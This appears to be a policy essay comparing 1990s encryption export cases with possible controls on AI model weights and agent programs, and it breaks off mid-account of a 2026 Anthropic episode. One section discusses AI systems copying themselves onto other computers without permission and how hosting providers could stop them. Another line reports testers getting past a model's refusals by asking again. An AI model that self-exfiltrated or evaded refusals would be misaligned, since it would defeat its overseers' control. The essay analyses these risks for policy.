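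Judges also ask why the government wants to restrict speech. If a rule singles out a subject or point of view, they apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a rule narrowly tailored to it. If the rule has nothing to do with the message, they apply a milder test called intermediate scrutiny. The usual model is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government wanted to keep the draft running smoothly regardless of his message. Under the O'Brien test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

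### Karn and the floppy disk

Karn was the engineer who could export the printed book *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing its source code. The State Department cleared the book in less than three weeks in early 1994. It then classified the disk as a "defense article" and rejected two appeals, the second in June 1995. Karn sued that September.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. The Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the Munitions List, so Karn could not argue that the department had misapplied its own rules, which left him only his constitutional claims.

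Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code. He found the rule content-neutral because officials controlled the disk to stop foreign targets from encrypting their messages, not because they disliked any idea in the code. He therefore applied the O'Brien test. Karn argued that the rule achieved nothing, since foreigners could already get the same code or the NSA could break it. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which judges should not second-guess. Karn had conceded that the printed code in the book took more time and effort to use than the disk, and Richey thought this was a rational basis for treating the two differently.

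Under the O'Brien test, a rule must serve an important interest. Richey accepted the government's word that this one did, which left little of the test. His approach made the hundreds of foreign encryption products that industry had counted legally irrelevant.

Karn appealed, but the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department before the appeal court ruled, and the judges sent the case back. The Commerce Department also refused to release the disk from export controls. After the January 2000 rules freed public source code, Karn agreed to have the case dismissed as moot. He had not won, but he wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

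### Bernstein and Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. A hash function scrambles data into a short output that nobody can work back from, and people use it to detect whether a file has changed. Although it does not encrypt anything by itself, two people who share a key can use it to produce the same random-looking numbers, which the sender adds to a message and the recipient subtracts. Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle to show that almost any hash function could become a cipher this way, and that the legal distinction was therefore absurd.

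The source code took up less than four printed pages. It omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one. Bernstein also described the method in an academic paper and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, the paper or the instructions. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department said it had not meant to restrict the paper. By then almost three years had passed since his first request, according to the list of filings kept by the EFF, which supported the lawsuit.

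The same list includes memos in which Justice Department lawyers doubted the rules. Theodore Olson, who headed the department's Office of Legal Counsel in the early 1980s, wrote that the ITAR reached "too broadly into an area of protected First Amendment speech". In January 1997 Bernstein, by then teaching in Chicago, got the Commerce Department to agree in writing not to act against him for teaching a cryptography class or giving his students software.

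Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein under both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's. The government appealed, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in the opinion that the licensing rules burdened scientific expression before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards.

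The first finding depended on how people use source code. Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use it "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations or economists use graphs". The NSA wanted to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", but Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove the protection given to speech. If it did, the government could require a license for anything a person said aloud once computers responded to spoken commands.

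The other two findings were easier to reach. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no more specific guidance. The rules also set no deadline after a referral to the president and allowed no court review. They therefore lacked the first two Freedman safeguards, so Fletcher did not need to consider the third. The government did not claim that Snuffle threatened direct and immediate harm to the country.

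Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used source code to discuss ideas, but thought most people wanted encryption code to protect their messages, not to read it. He therefore considered exporting it "more like conduct than speech". He thought Bernstein could ask the court to protect his own academic work but could not have the rules struck down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's point and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

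Fletcher had better evidence, because Bernstein submitted statements from cryptographers and programmers about how they communicated in source code, and the government did not rebut them. But she kept the ruling narrow. She wrote that not all software is expressive ("Much of it surely is not") and gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had presented evidence about object code's expressive uses.

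The opinion is not binding on any court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 when it agreed to the government's request for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The rehearing never took place. After the government relaxed its rules, the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000 (Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016)). Bernstein then challenged the new rules. In October 2002 the government told Patel that it would not enforce several parts of them, according to a press release circulated in McCullagh's *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed* (2002). The following July, Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he could not show that the rules threatened him. Bernstein announced in October that the case had ended "for now" (cr.yp.to's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003)).

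Bernstein's case was dismissed, according to his announcement, Brausch's case summary and a news report by McCullagh (2003). Some later accounts get this wrong. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled with Bernstein, and Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case. The confusion may come from Junger's case, which did end in a settlement.

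### Junger and the course website

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to put several encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code without a licence, but he would need one to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

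A federal judge in Ohio ruled against Junger in 1998. The judge reasoned, much as Nelson later did, that people export encryption code for what it does and seldom to communicate ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* on April 4, 2000. The three judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share ideas about their work. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

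The judges did not strike down the export rules. They wrote that a program's function matters when a court decides how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The judges sent the case back for another hearing because the evidence did not settle either point and the government had just changed the rules. Junger recalled in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* that he settled instead of risking the victory. The ruling that source code is speech therefore still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

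A law blog's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of "strategic amelioration", or relaxing rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The timing in Bernstein's case and the government's promise not to enforce the remaining rules both fit this explanation. But the same changes also benefited Karn, who had lost in court, and the government had strong commercial reasons to make them.

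### Rules about what code does

Even a court that accepts code as speech may let the government restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who ran a hackers' magazine, for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A 1998 copyright law banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, cited *Bernstein* and agreed that the program's source code was speech. It still upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program because, in the judges' words quoted by Rozenshtein, the law was a "content-neutral regulation with an incidental effect on a speech component".

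Other courts have reached similar results. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a judge let the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor software go ahead, despite his argument that "code is speech." In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected another challenge to the copyright law that Corley had broken. It acknowledged that the law might make it harder to express some things in code but said that the law did not target that expression.

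Files for printing guns are a closer parallel to weights, because someone who downloads such a file can use it to make a weapon. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the State Department's export rules for a Texas group that wanted to post these files online. The majority thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the group while the lawsuit continued, and did not decide whether the files were speech. One judge dissented and cited *Corley* in favour of protecting them. In *Rigby*, a later case about homemade "ghost guns", the court also upheld a restriction on files without deciding whether they were expressive.

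*Corley* and *Bernstein* differ partly because the rules worked differently. The copyright law banned a defined kind of tool, and a judge heard the evidence before ordering Corley to stop. Bernstein faced officials who could refuse permission for almost any reason, without review by a court. Fletcher quoted a Supreme Court ruling that the government may sometimes prohibit a manner of speech but may not give an official unlimited discretion over who may use it. A precise ban on publishing certain AI models could therefore survive where a vague licensing rule would not, although the ban would stop more people from publishing.

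### Are model weights speech?

Unlike source code, model weights are not written by anyone or read for their meaning, and Rozenshtein bases his case against protecting them on this difference. He compares a short program for a toy model with a list of the model's weights. Someone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert cannot tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. At 500 numbers a page, a real model with 10 billion weights would fill 20 million pages, so publishing it as a book, as Zimmermann did with PGP, would be absurd. Rozenshtein considers weights mainly instructions to a machine, like object code.

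Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. They also claim that the Ninth Circuit had already refused to protect object code, but Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* left that question open, so the case supports the comparison less than they suggest.

Researchers learn from one another's weights, which they download to test a model or repeat an experiment. Rozenshtein responds that this does not make weights speech, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Letting someone take a padlock apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not turn the padlock into speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover almost everything, because almost any object can convey information about itself. Kerr made this argument against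 the reasoning in *Junger*, so a judge who found it convincing might also doubt that source code is protected.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the strongest argument on the other side. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, limits the argument to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Their developers choose the text and how much weight to give each part. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when algorithms do much of the compiling. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. China's government recognises this and checks both the training data and the answers of Chinese models for political content.

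Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read the weights. He argues that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, yet the First Amendment protects the music. He admits that a disc reproduces a particular recording, while a model compresses its training text so heavily that it usually reproduces no single work and states no single idea, but he says the Supreme Court has never required speech to carry a clear message.

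This argument would be strong against a law that prohibited training a model on certain political opinions. It is weaker against a rule that applies only to models that can break into computer networks, because officials can enforce that rule without considering what views a model expresses. Mark and Scher warn, however, that courts might still treat some safety tests as rules about content. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon requires judging what it writes, so a rule based on that test might face strict scrutiny.

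The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think a court could similarly accept the danger of biological weapons as a justification but might find the danger of losing control of AI too speculative.

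The government could struggle to meet even the milder test. Under *Junger*, officials would have to show that a rule against publishing weights would reduce a real harm. They could present tests of a model's hacking ability, which would be better evidence than the government offered about Snuffle. But a developer could reply that foreigners had already published an equally capable model, so keeping an American one off the internet would change nothing. Richey refused to consider that argument in Karn's case, but the Sixth Circuit's test makes it relevant. Judges may still defer to the president on national security.

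Even if weights are not speech, a ban could restrict the people who use them to write or make images. Rozenshtein compares this to banning the sale of a video game, which would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not speech. In 2024 he thought this problem was limited because most people used hosted models. More people now depend on open models, which Vagle describes as "surging in popularity" in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

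Whether the First Amendment covers a language model's output is a separate dispute. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) argues that most proposed limits on AI's answers are unconstitutional. Alexander Tsesis, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech*, 2026), emphasises that language models lack the consciousness of human speakers. A court could protect text that people produce with a model and still let the government control the model file, which is roughly what Mark and Scher expect.

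### A licence that could survive

In March 2024, the digital rights group CDT told the Commerce Department that the department might have to tailor any rules on open models to the First Amendment (CDT, 2024). Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The government would then have a better chance of defending the system if a court ruled that weights are speech.

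A law requiring permission to release AI models could avoid the flaws that Fletcher found in the encryption rules. It could name the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal, specify how officials must test for them, set a deadline for the decision, and require the government to go to court to block a release. Mark and Scher believe that a scheme with such safeguards would probably be lawful even if the First Amendment covers AI models. They favour restrictions on dangerous models, and Scher works at MIRI, which campaigns for such restrictions.

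The existing export rules would be a poor basis for such a scheme. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which now governs them, exempts licensing decisions from ordinary court review, much as the law did in the 1990s. Someone refused permission to publish could still bring a constitutional claim, as Karn did, but the lack of ordinary review would itself be an argument against the rule. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new law that allows licensing decisions to be challenged in court.

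Deadlines are harder to set for weights than for films. A missed deadline for a film may let people see something a court would have banned, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Freedman allows a short delay while a judge decides, but a thorough safety test may take weeks, and the developer may dispute the result. The law would have to give officials enough time to test a model without letting them hold it back indefinitely.

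### Agent programs that people can read

An agent program has a much stronger claim to protection than weights do. Programmers write it in languages such as Python, discuss it, and correct one another's mistakes, as cryptographers did with Snuffle. Mark and Scher make the same point about the algorithms that train and run models, which engineers write and study as text. *Junger* covers source code in general, so a developer in Ohio publishing an agent program could rely on a binding ruling that it is speech.

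Paradis would instead protect model weights more than algorithms. He classes weights as a compilation of speech and algorithms as instructions, which courts have let the government restrict under the O'Brien test. But courts that follow *Bernstein* or *Junger* are unlikely to protect readable code less than a list of numbers. The practical difference may still be small for agent programs, because the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* also expected judges to consider what code does.

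Agent programs also contain ordinary English. A programmer may tell the model in a few paragraphs what its job is, which tools it may use and when to stop, and the model follows these instructions when the program runs. Bernstein's English instructions explained Snuffle to a human programmer, and Fletcher thought they deserved protection even more clearly than the code did. Instructions to an agent also control what the program does, but they are close to the spoken commands that Fletcher foresaw in 1999, when she warned against letting the government license speech because a computer could act on it.

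The government could try a rule like the one in *Corley* and prohibit programs designed for a specific harmful purpose, such as breaking into computers without permission. It would have more trouble defending a requirement that all agent programs be licensed. The same loop that lets a model attack a network also lets it book a flight or test software, so the requirement would restrict much harmless code. Officials would also have to show that it reduced a real danger. That would be hard, because an agent program can do little without a capable model and any competent programmer can write another one.

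## Whether model weights and agent programs spread like encryption code

A programmer can replace a banned agent program in an afternoon, but replacing the weights of a leading model takes a company with skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power. Once either is online, nobody can remove every copy, as with PGP. The table compares the three, with the weights of Kimi K3, the open-weight model Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as the example of a leading model's weights.

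| Property | PGP | A minimal agent program | The weights of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One floppy disk, at most 1.44 megabytes | 100 to 200 lines of text | 1.56 terabytes |
| Cost to create | One programmer's work over several years, then volunteers' | A few hours' work | Probably millions of dollars of computing, plus research and experiments |
| Cost to run | An ordinary personal computer | An ordinary personal computer, plus access to a model | 8 to 32 AI chips, or about $64 an hour to rent 32 older ones |
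| Who can write a substitute | A competent programmer with a published algorithm | Almost any programmer, or an AI model that writes code | A small number of companies |
| How fast it goes out of date | Slowly, since a sound cipher can last for decades | Slowly, since it improves with the model it calls | Within months as a leading model, though it keeps its abilities |
| Can anyone recall it? | No | No | No |

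### A million floppy disks

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the model. At 4 bits each, they should take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as measured in Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out computers for AI. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts of the model that Moonshot did not reduce to 4 bits, including the part that processes images. The 4-bit weights also need extra numbers to set their scale.

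Either way, K3 would fill about a million 1.44-megabyte floppy disks, whereas the copy of PGP that Garfinkel saw change hands in 1993 was on a single disk.

Connections have become faster too. A good modem of the early 1990s carried 14,400 bits a second and needed about 14 minutes to send a full floppy disk. At one gigabit a second, K3 takes

1.56 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ 1 billion bits a second ≈ 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

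Hyperstack had a faster connection, and four of its machines each downloaded a complete copy in about 32 minutes. The file fits on a single portable drive. The file's size is a nuisance for a hobbyist but would not stop it from spreading.

Running the model is harder. AI chips, also called accelerators, work quickly only when the weights are in their own memory. Nvidia's H100, an older but still common accelerator, has about 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could hold K3's weights but little else. Hyperstack used 32 because it needed more room and because the software has to divide the model evenly among the chips. Newer chips hold more. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators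 for serving the model.

Few people own such machines, but many could rent them. Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour at its cheapest rate, which comes to a few hundred dollars for an afternoon or about $46,000 for a month. One day after Moonshot published the weights, the company had K3 answering questions 11 minutes after starting the software.

Someone who only wants to use an open model can pay a company that already runs it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by having them attack a simulated company network. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt cost $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

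K3 could even run on a home computer without accelerators, though very slowly. The model uses only about 104 billion of its weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 52 gigabytes. A computer that had to read them all from a fast drive, at seven gigabytes a second, would need more than seven seconds per token, or about two hours for a 1,000-token answer. vLLM's developers got 118 tokens a second from 16 of Nvidia's latest chips, which is fast enough to produce the same answer in under nine seconds. An attack that takes millions of tokens is impractical on the home computer.

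Anyone with a modest budget can therefore use K3 despite the hardware it needs. But they usually have to go through a company, which PGP's users never had to do. A government that cannot recall the file can still require that company to check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse the model.

### A hundred lines of Python

Agent programs need no such hardware, and a useful one can be very short. In July 2025 the makers of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems used to test AI models, announced mini-SWE-agent, an agent program of 100 lines. Connecting to the model, running its commands and starting the program take another 100 lines, according to SWE-agent's description of the project. A model using the agent solved 65 percent of a standard set of 500 problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74 percent with it.

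An agent program only has to send the model a task, run the command in its reply, send back the output and repeat. A programmer who knows that much, or an AI model that writes software, could write a working version without seeing anyone else's code. An effective ban would have to cover the description as well as the program. The State Department tried something similar when it told Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence for his English instructions.

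Moonshot AI's results suggest that the best agent programs are not much better than simple ones, at least for programming, which weakens the case for a ban. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Moonshot's K3 model scored 67.5 with the company's own agent program and 67.3 with the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Scores varied far more between models, with leading American models ranging from 59 to 73 on the test's official leaderboard.

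Other tasks may depend more on the program. The security firms Vidoc and Aisle reproduced some of Claude Mythos's published findings using software that coordinated several older models. But they did this within weeks, so a small team can build even a more elaborate agent program.

A ban on agent programs would therefore repeat the encryption controls quite closely. Large companies would obey it and leave agents out of their products, so casual users might never run one, just as many people in the 1990s never replaced a 40-bit browser. But anyone who wanted an agent for an attack could write one, and those are the people it is most important for a safety rule to stop.

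### Who could train another Kimi K3?

Nobody can write a model's weights from a description. A rival that had Moonshot's design would still need training data and many chips running for months, and would have to solve the many problems the description leaves out.

The cost of the final training run can be estimated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI, puts the training of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, at about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages 40 percent of that speed, the number of hours of work for one chip is

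5.8 × 10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 4.1 million.

A thousand chips would finish in about 170 days. Renting them at Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $8 million, a large sum for an individual but a small one for a technology company or a government.

The final training run is only part of the cost. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that the USD4.6 million reported for another of the company's models was "not an official number" and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Those experiments also produce know-how that a newcomer with the same budget would lack.

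The clearest difference from encryption is the number of producers. By 1999 Hoffman and colleagues had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, and a single programmer could have written many of them. In 2026 the open models that AISI and Epoch AI ranked highest for hacking ability came from a few Chinese companies. An American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped any of those releases, so in the short run it would have had the same weakness as the encryption controls.

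But a few companies are easier to influence than programmers in 35 countries. If the Chinese government told its companies to stop publishing their best models, the supply of open weights at that level could shrink quickly. It has not done so. The day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", although The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could achieve more than a ban by either one, but it would have to come before the number of capable developers grows much further. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were already among the leaders in open weights.

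### Compression, small models and distillation

The cost of training and running a model helps keep a ban effective only until someone finds a cheaper way to get the same abilities. Developers have several ways to cut these costs.

One is compression, which means storing each weight less precisely. Moonshot trained K3 to work well at 4 bits per weight, which already makes it almost three-quarters smaller than the 5.6 terabytes it would take up at 16 bits. Compressing it further will probably make it less capable. Even at 2 bits per weight, K3 would occupy at least 0.7 terabytes and need about nine H100s, so compression alone will not let it run on an ordinary home computer.

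Small models are a bigger problem for a ban. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any size within a year. If that pattern holds, a home computer in the summer of 2027 will run models with abilities that needed a data centre in 2026. A ban on publishing only very large models would then delay the spread of a given ability by about a year.

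Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation over time. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January, scores 148.2, a gap too small to show which is better. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply add computing power and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). A law that applies only above a fixed amount of training computation, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, will fail to cover a growing number of capable models unless Congress lowers the threshold.

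Developers can also save effort through distillation, in which they train one model on the answers of another. Fortune reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model, Inkling. Once a model's weights are published, others can distill it on their own machines without being monitored. To distill a hosted model, they need accounts that the provider can monitor and close. A ban on publishing weights would not prevent distillation from hosted models.

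Distillation may copy some abilities less well than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives this as a possible reason why K3 was weaker at hacking than its other results would suggest. If K3 learned from American hosted models, it would have got few examples of attack code from them, because their safeguards block many requests for it. Filters on hosted models would then slow the transfer of dangerous skills to open models, as well as stopping individual attackers. But this explanation is still a guess about how Moonshot trained K3.

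### How far behind are open models?

The combined effect of all this shows in how long open models take to match closed ones. Several groups have measured this lag, including CAISI, which found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

| Source | What it covers | How far open models were behind |
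|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

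AISI found a similar range of gaps within hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In carrying out a whole attack on a simulated network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

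*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading models on two tests. In the first, K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20. In the second, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it beat GLM-5.2, which had averaged 11, and it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

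All of these estimates put open models less than a year behind. Defenders can use that time to fix their systems before anyone can download a comparable model without safeguards. A worldwide ban on publishing the most capable weights could lengthen the delay, perhaps until a company without such a rule caught up or a thief stole a closed model's weights. An American ban would have lengthened it little in 2026, because Chinese companies led in open releases.

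The leading open models also replace one another quickly. GLM-5.2 was the best open model for hacking in June 2026, K3 overtook it in July, and Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first in October. A real drawback of licensing is that a developer who had to wait six months for approval might publish a model that nobody wanted any more. But regulators may still have reason to worry about an outdated model, because it can do everything it could do at release and becomes less dangerous only as people repair the systems it can attack.

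### Software that copies itself

Some people worry more about an AI system copying itself to other computers without permission than about what a user will do with it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the skills this would require. Models' success rate on these tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though the institute had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. Models have improved a good deal since then, so their success rate is probably higher now.

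Such a system would not apply for a licence, so an export rule would bind only people and companies, such as the developer who publishes the weights and the library that distributes them. The rule could still help before a model's release, because a system based on a closed model would have to get the weights out of its developer's computers, which the developer can guard. Once the weights are public, the system could download them as anyone else can, and a ban would no longer help.

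Each copy also needs hardware to run on. A full-speed copy of K3 needs at least eight of the newest accelerators or 32 older ones, and the owner of those machines can turn them off. The system would have to rent them, which takes money and an account, or break into them. Because the machines are expensive, their owners have good reason to watch how they are used. Companies that rent out computing power are therefore better placed than export officials to notice and stop an unauthorised copy.

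This protection is weaker for small models. A model that fits on a home computer could run on far more machines, and their owners would be less likely to notice it. Criminals have hidden software on other people's computers for decades. But a small model would be about a year behind larger models in capability, if Epoch AI's estimate still holds. An agent program that copied itself without weights would be easier to stop, because it would depend on a hosted model whose provider could close its account.

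### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a capable model can help its user attack strangers. Criminals can use encryption to hide evidence, and that has real victims, but encrypting a file does not break into anyone's computer. The police can also look for evidence elsewhere, and Denning and Baugh found that in the 1990s they usually did.

In an example Epoch AI gave in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have had to click once. Firefox's developers publish changes to its source code before the corrected version reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. The developers could deliver fixes faster, but hospitals and power companies often take much longer to update their systems.

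Safeguards in open models did little to prevent this kind of use. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI gave it. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Open models also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face in July. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because extortionists can change their methods in a week and hospitals cannot. ORF Middle East, a think tank, replies in effect that hospitals may have no better choice. The most capable American models for this work are available only to a few hundred approved organisations, and nobody can predict whether the next victim will be one of them.

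Both arguments have merit, but at different times. When a new ability first appears, attackers can use it immediately while most defenders still have to fix their systems, so delaying open release helps the defenders. Once the ability has spread, keeping open models from a hospital only leaves it worse equipped than its attackers. The encryption controls never had an early period when they made ordinary users safer, because those users would have benefited from strong encryption from the first day.

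Open weights also let users keep their data private, as PGP does. AISI notes that people can run these models without sending any data to the developer, and that the developer cannot later change or withdraw them. A doctor or lawyer may need that privacy as much as they need encrypted email. The provider of a hosted model can promise confidentiality, but users have to trust the provider to keep that promise.

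## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models

When a company hosts a model, officials can find the company and give it orders. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led to two of its models going offline worldwide within hours. In January 2025, the department had written a rule for model weights, but it abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. Both measures relied on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which have covered most encryption since the end of 1996. Neither applied to weights that the public could already download.

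### A rule for unpublished weights

The Bureau of Export Administration, since renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but BIS also added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. A company would have needed a licence to export such weights if it had used 10^26 or more arithmetic operations to train the model. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Kimi K2.5, that is

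10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million hours of work for one H100,

or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Universities and most start-ups could not spend that much on a training run, so the threshold kept them out of the rule. But it might also have missed some leading models. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about one-seventeenth of the threshold and training OpenAI's GPT-5 about two-thirds, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Like the limits on key length, a fixed limit on computation goes out of date.

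The rule exempted published weights, however much computation had gone into them. In 1996 the bureau had done the opposite with encryption software, keeping it under control even after publication. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the exemption to the practical impossibility of containing weights once they are online. An essay in Just Security gives another reason not to control open models: developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and the controls would still do little about misuse inside the United States.

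Reddie's reason explains why a government would not try to control files that are already public, but not why a developer should be free to publish the next model without permission. The exemption also had the odd result that a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone.

Companies had 120 days to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule while the department prepared a formal notice. No company had to apply for a licence, so the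 rule provides no evidence about whether such a control could keep weights in the country. Its withdrawal left officials without an existing control on AI models when they wanted to restrict two of them a year later.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each exchange and blocked apparent requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

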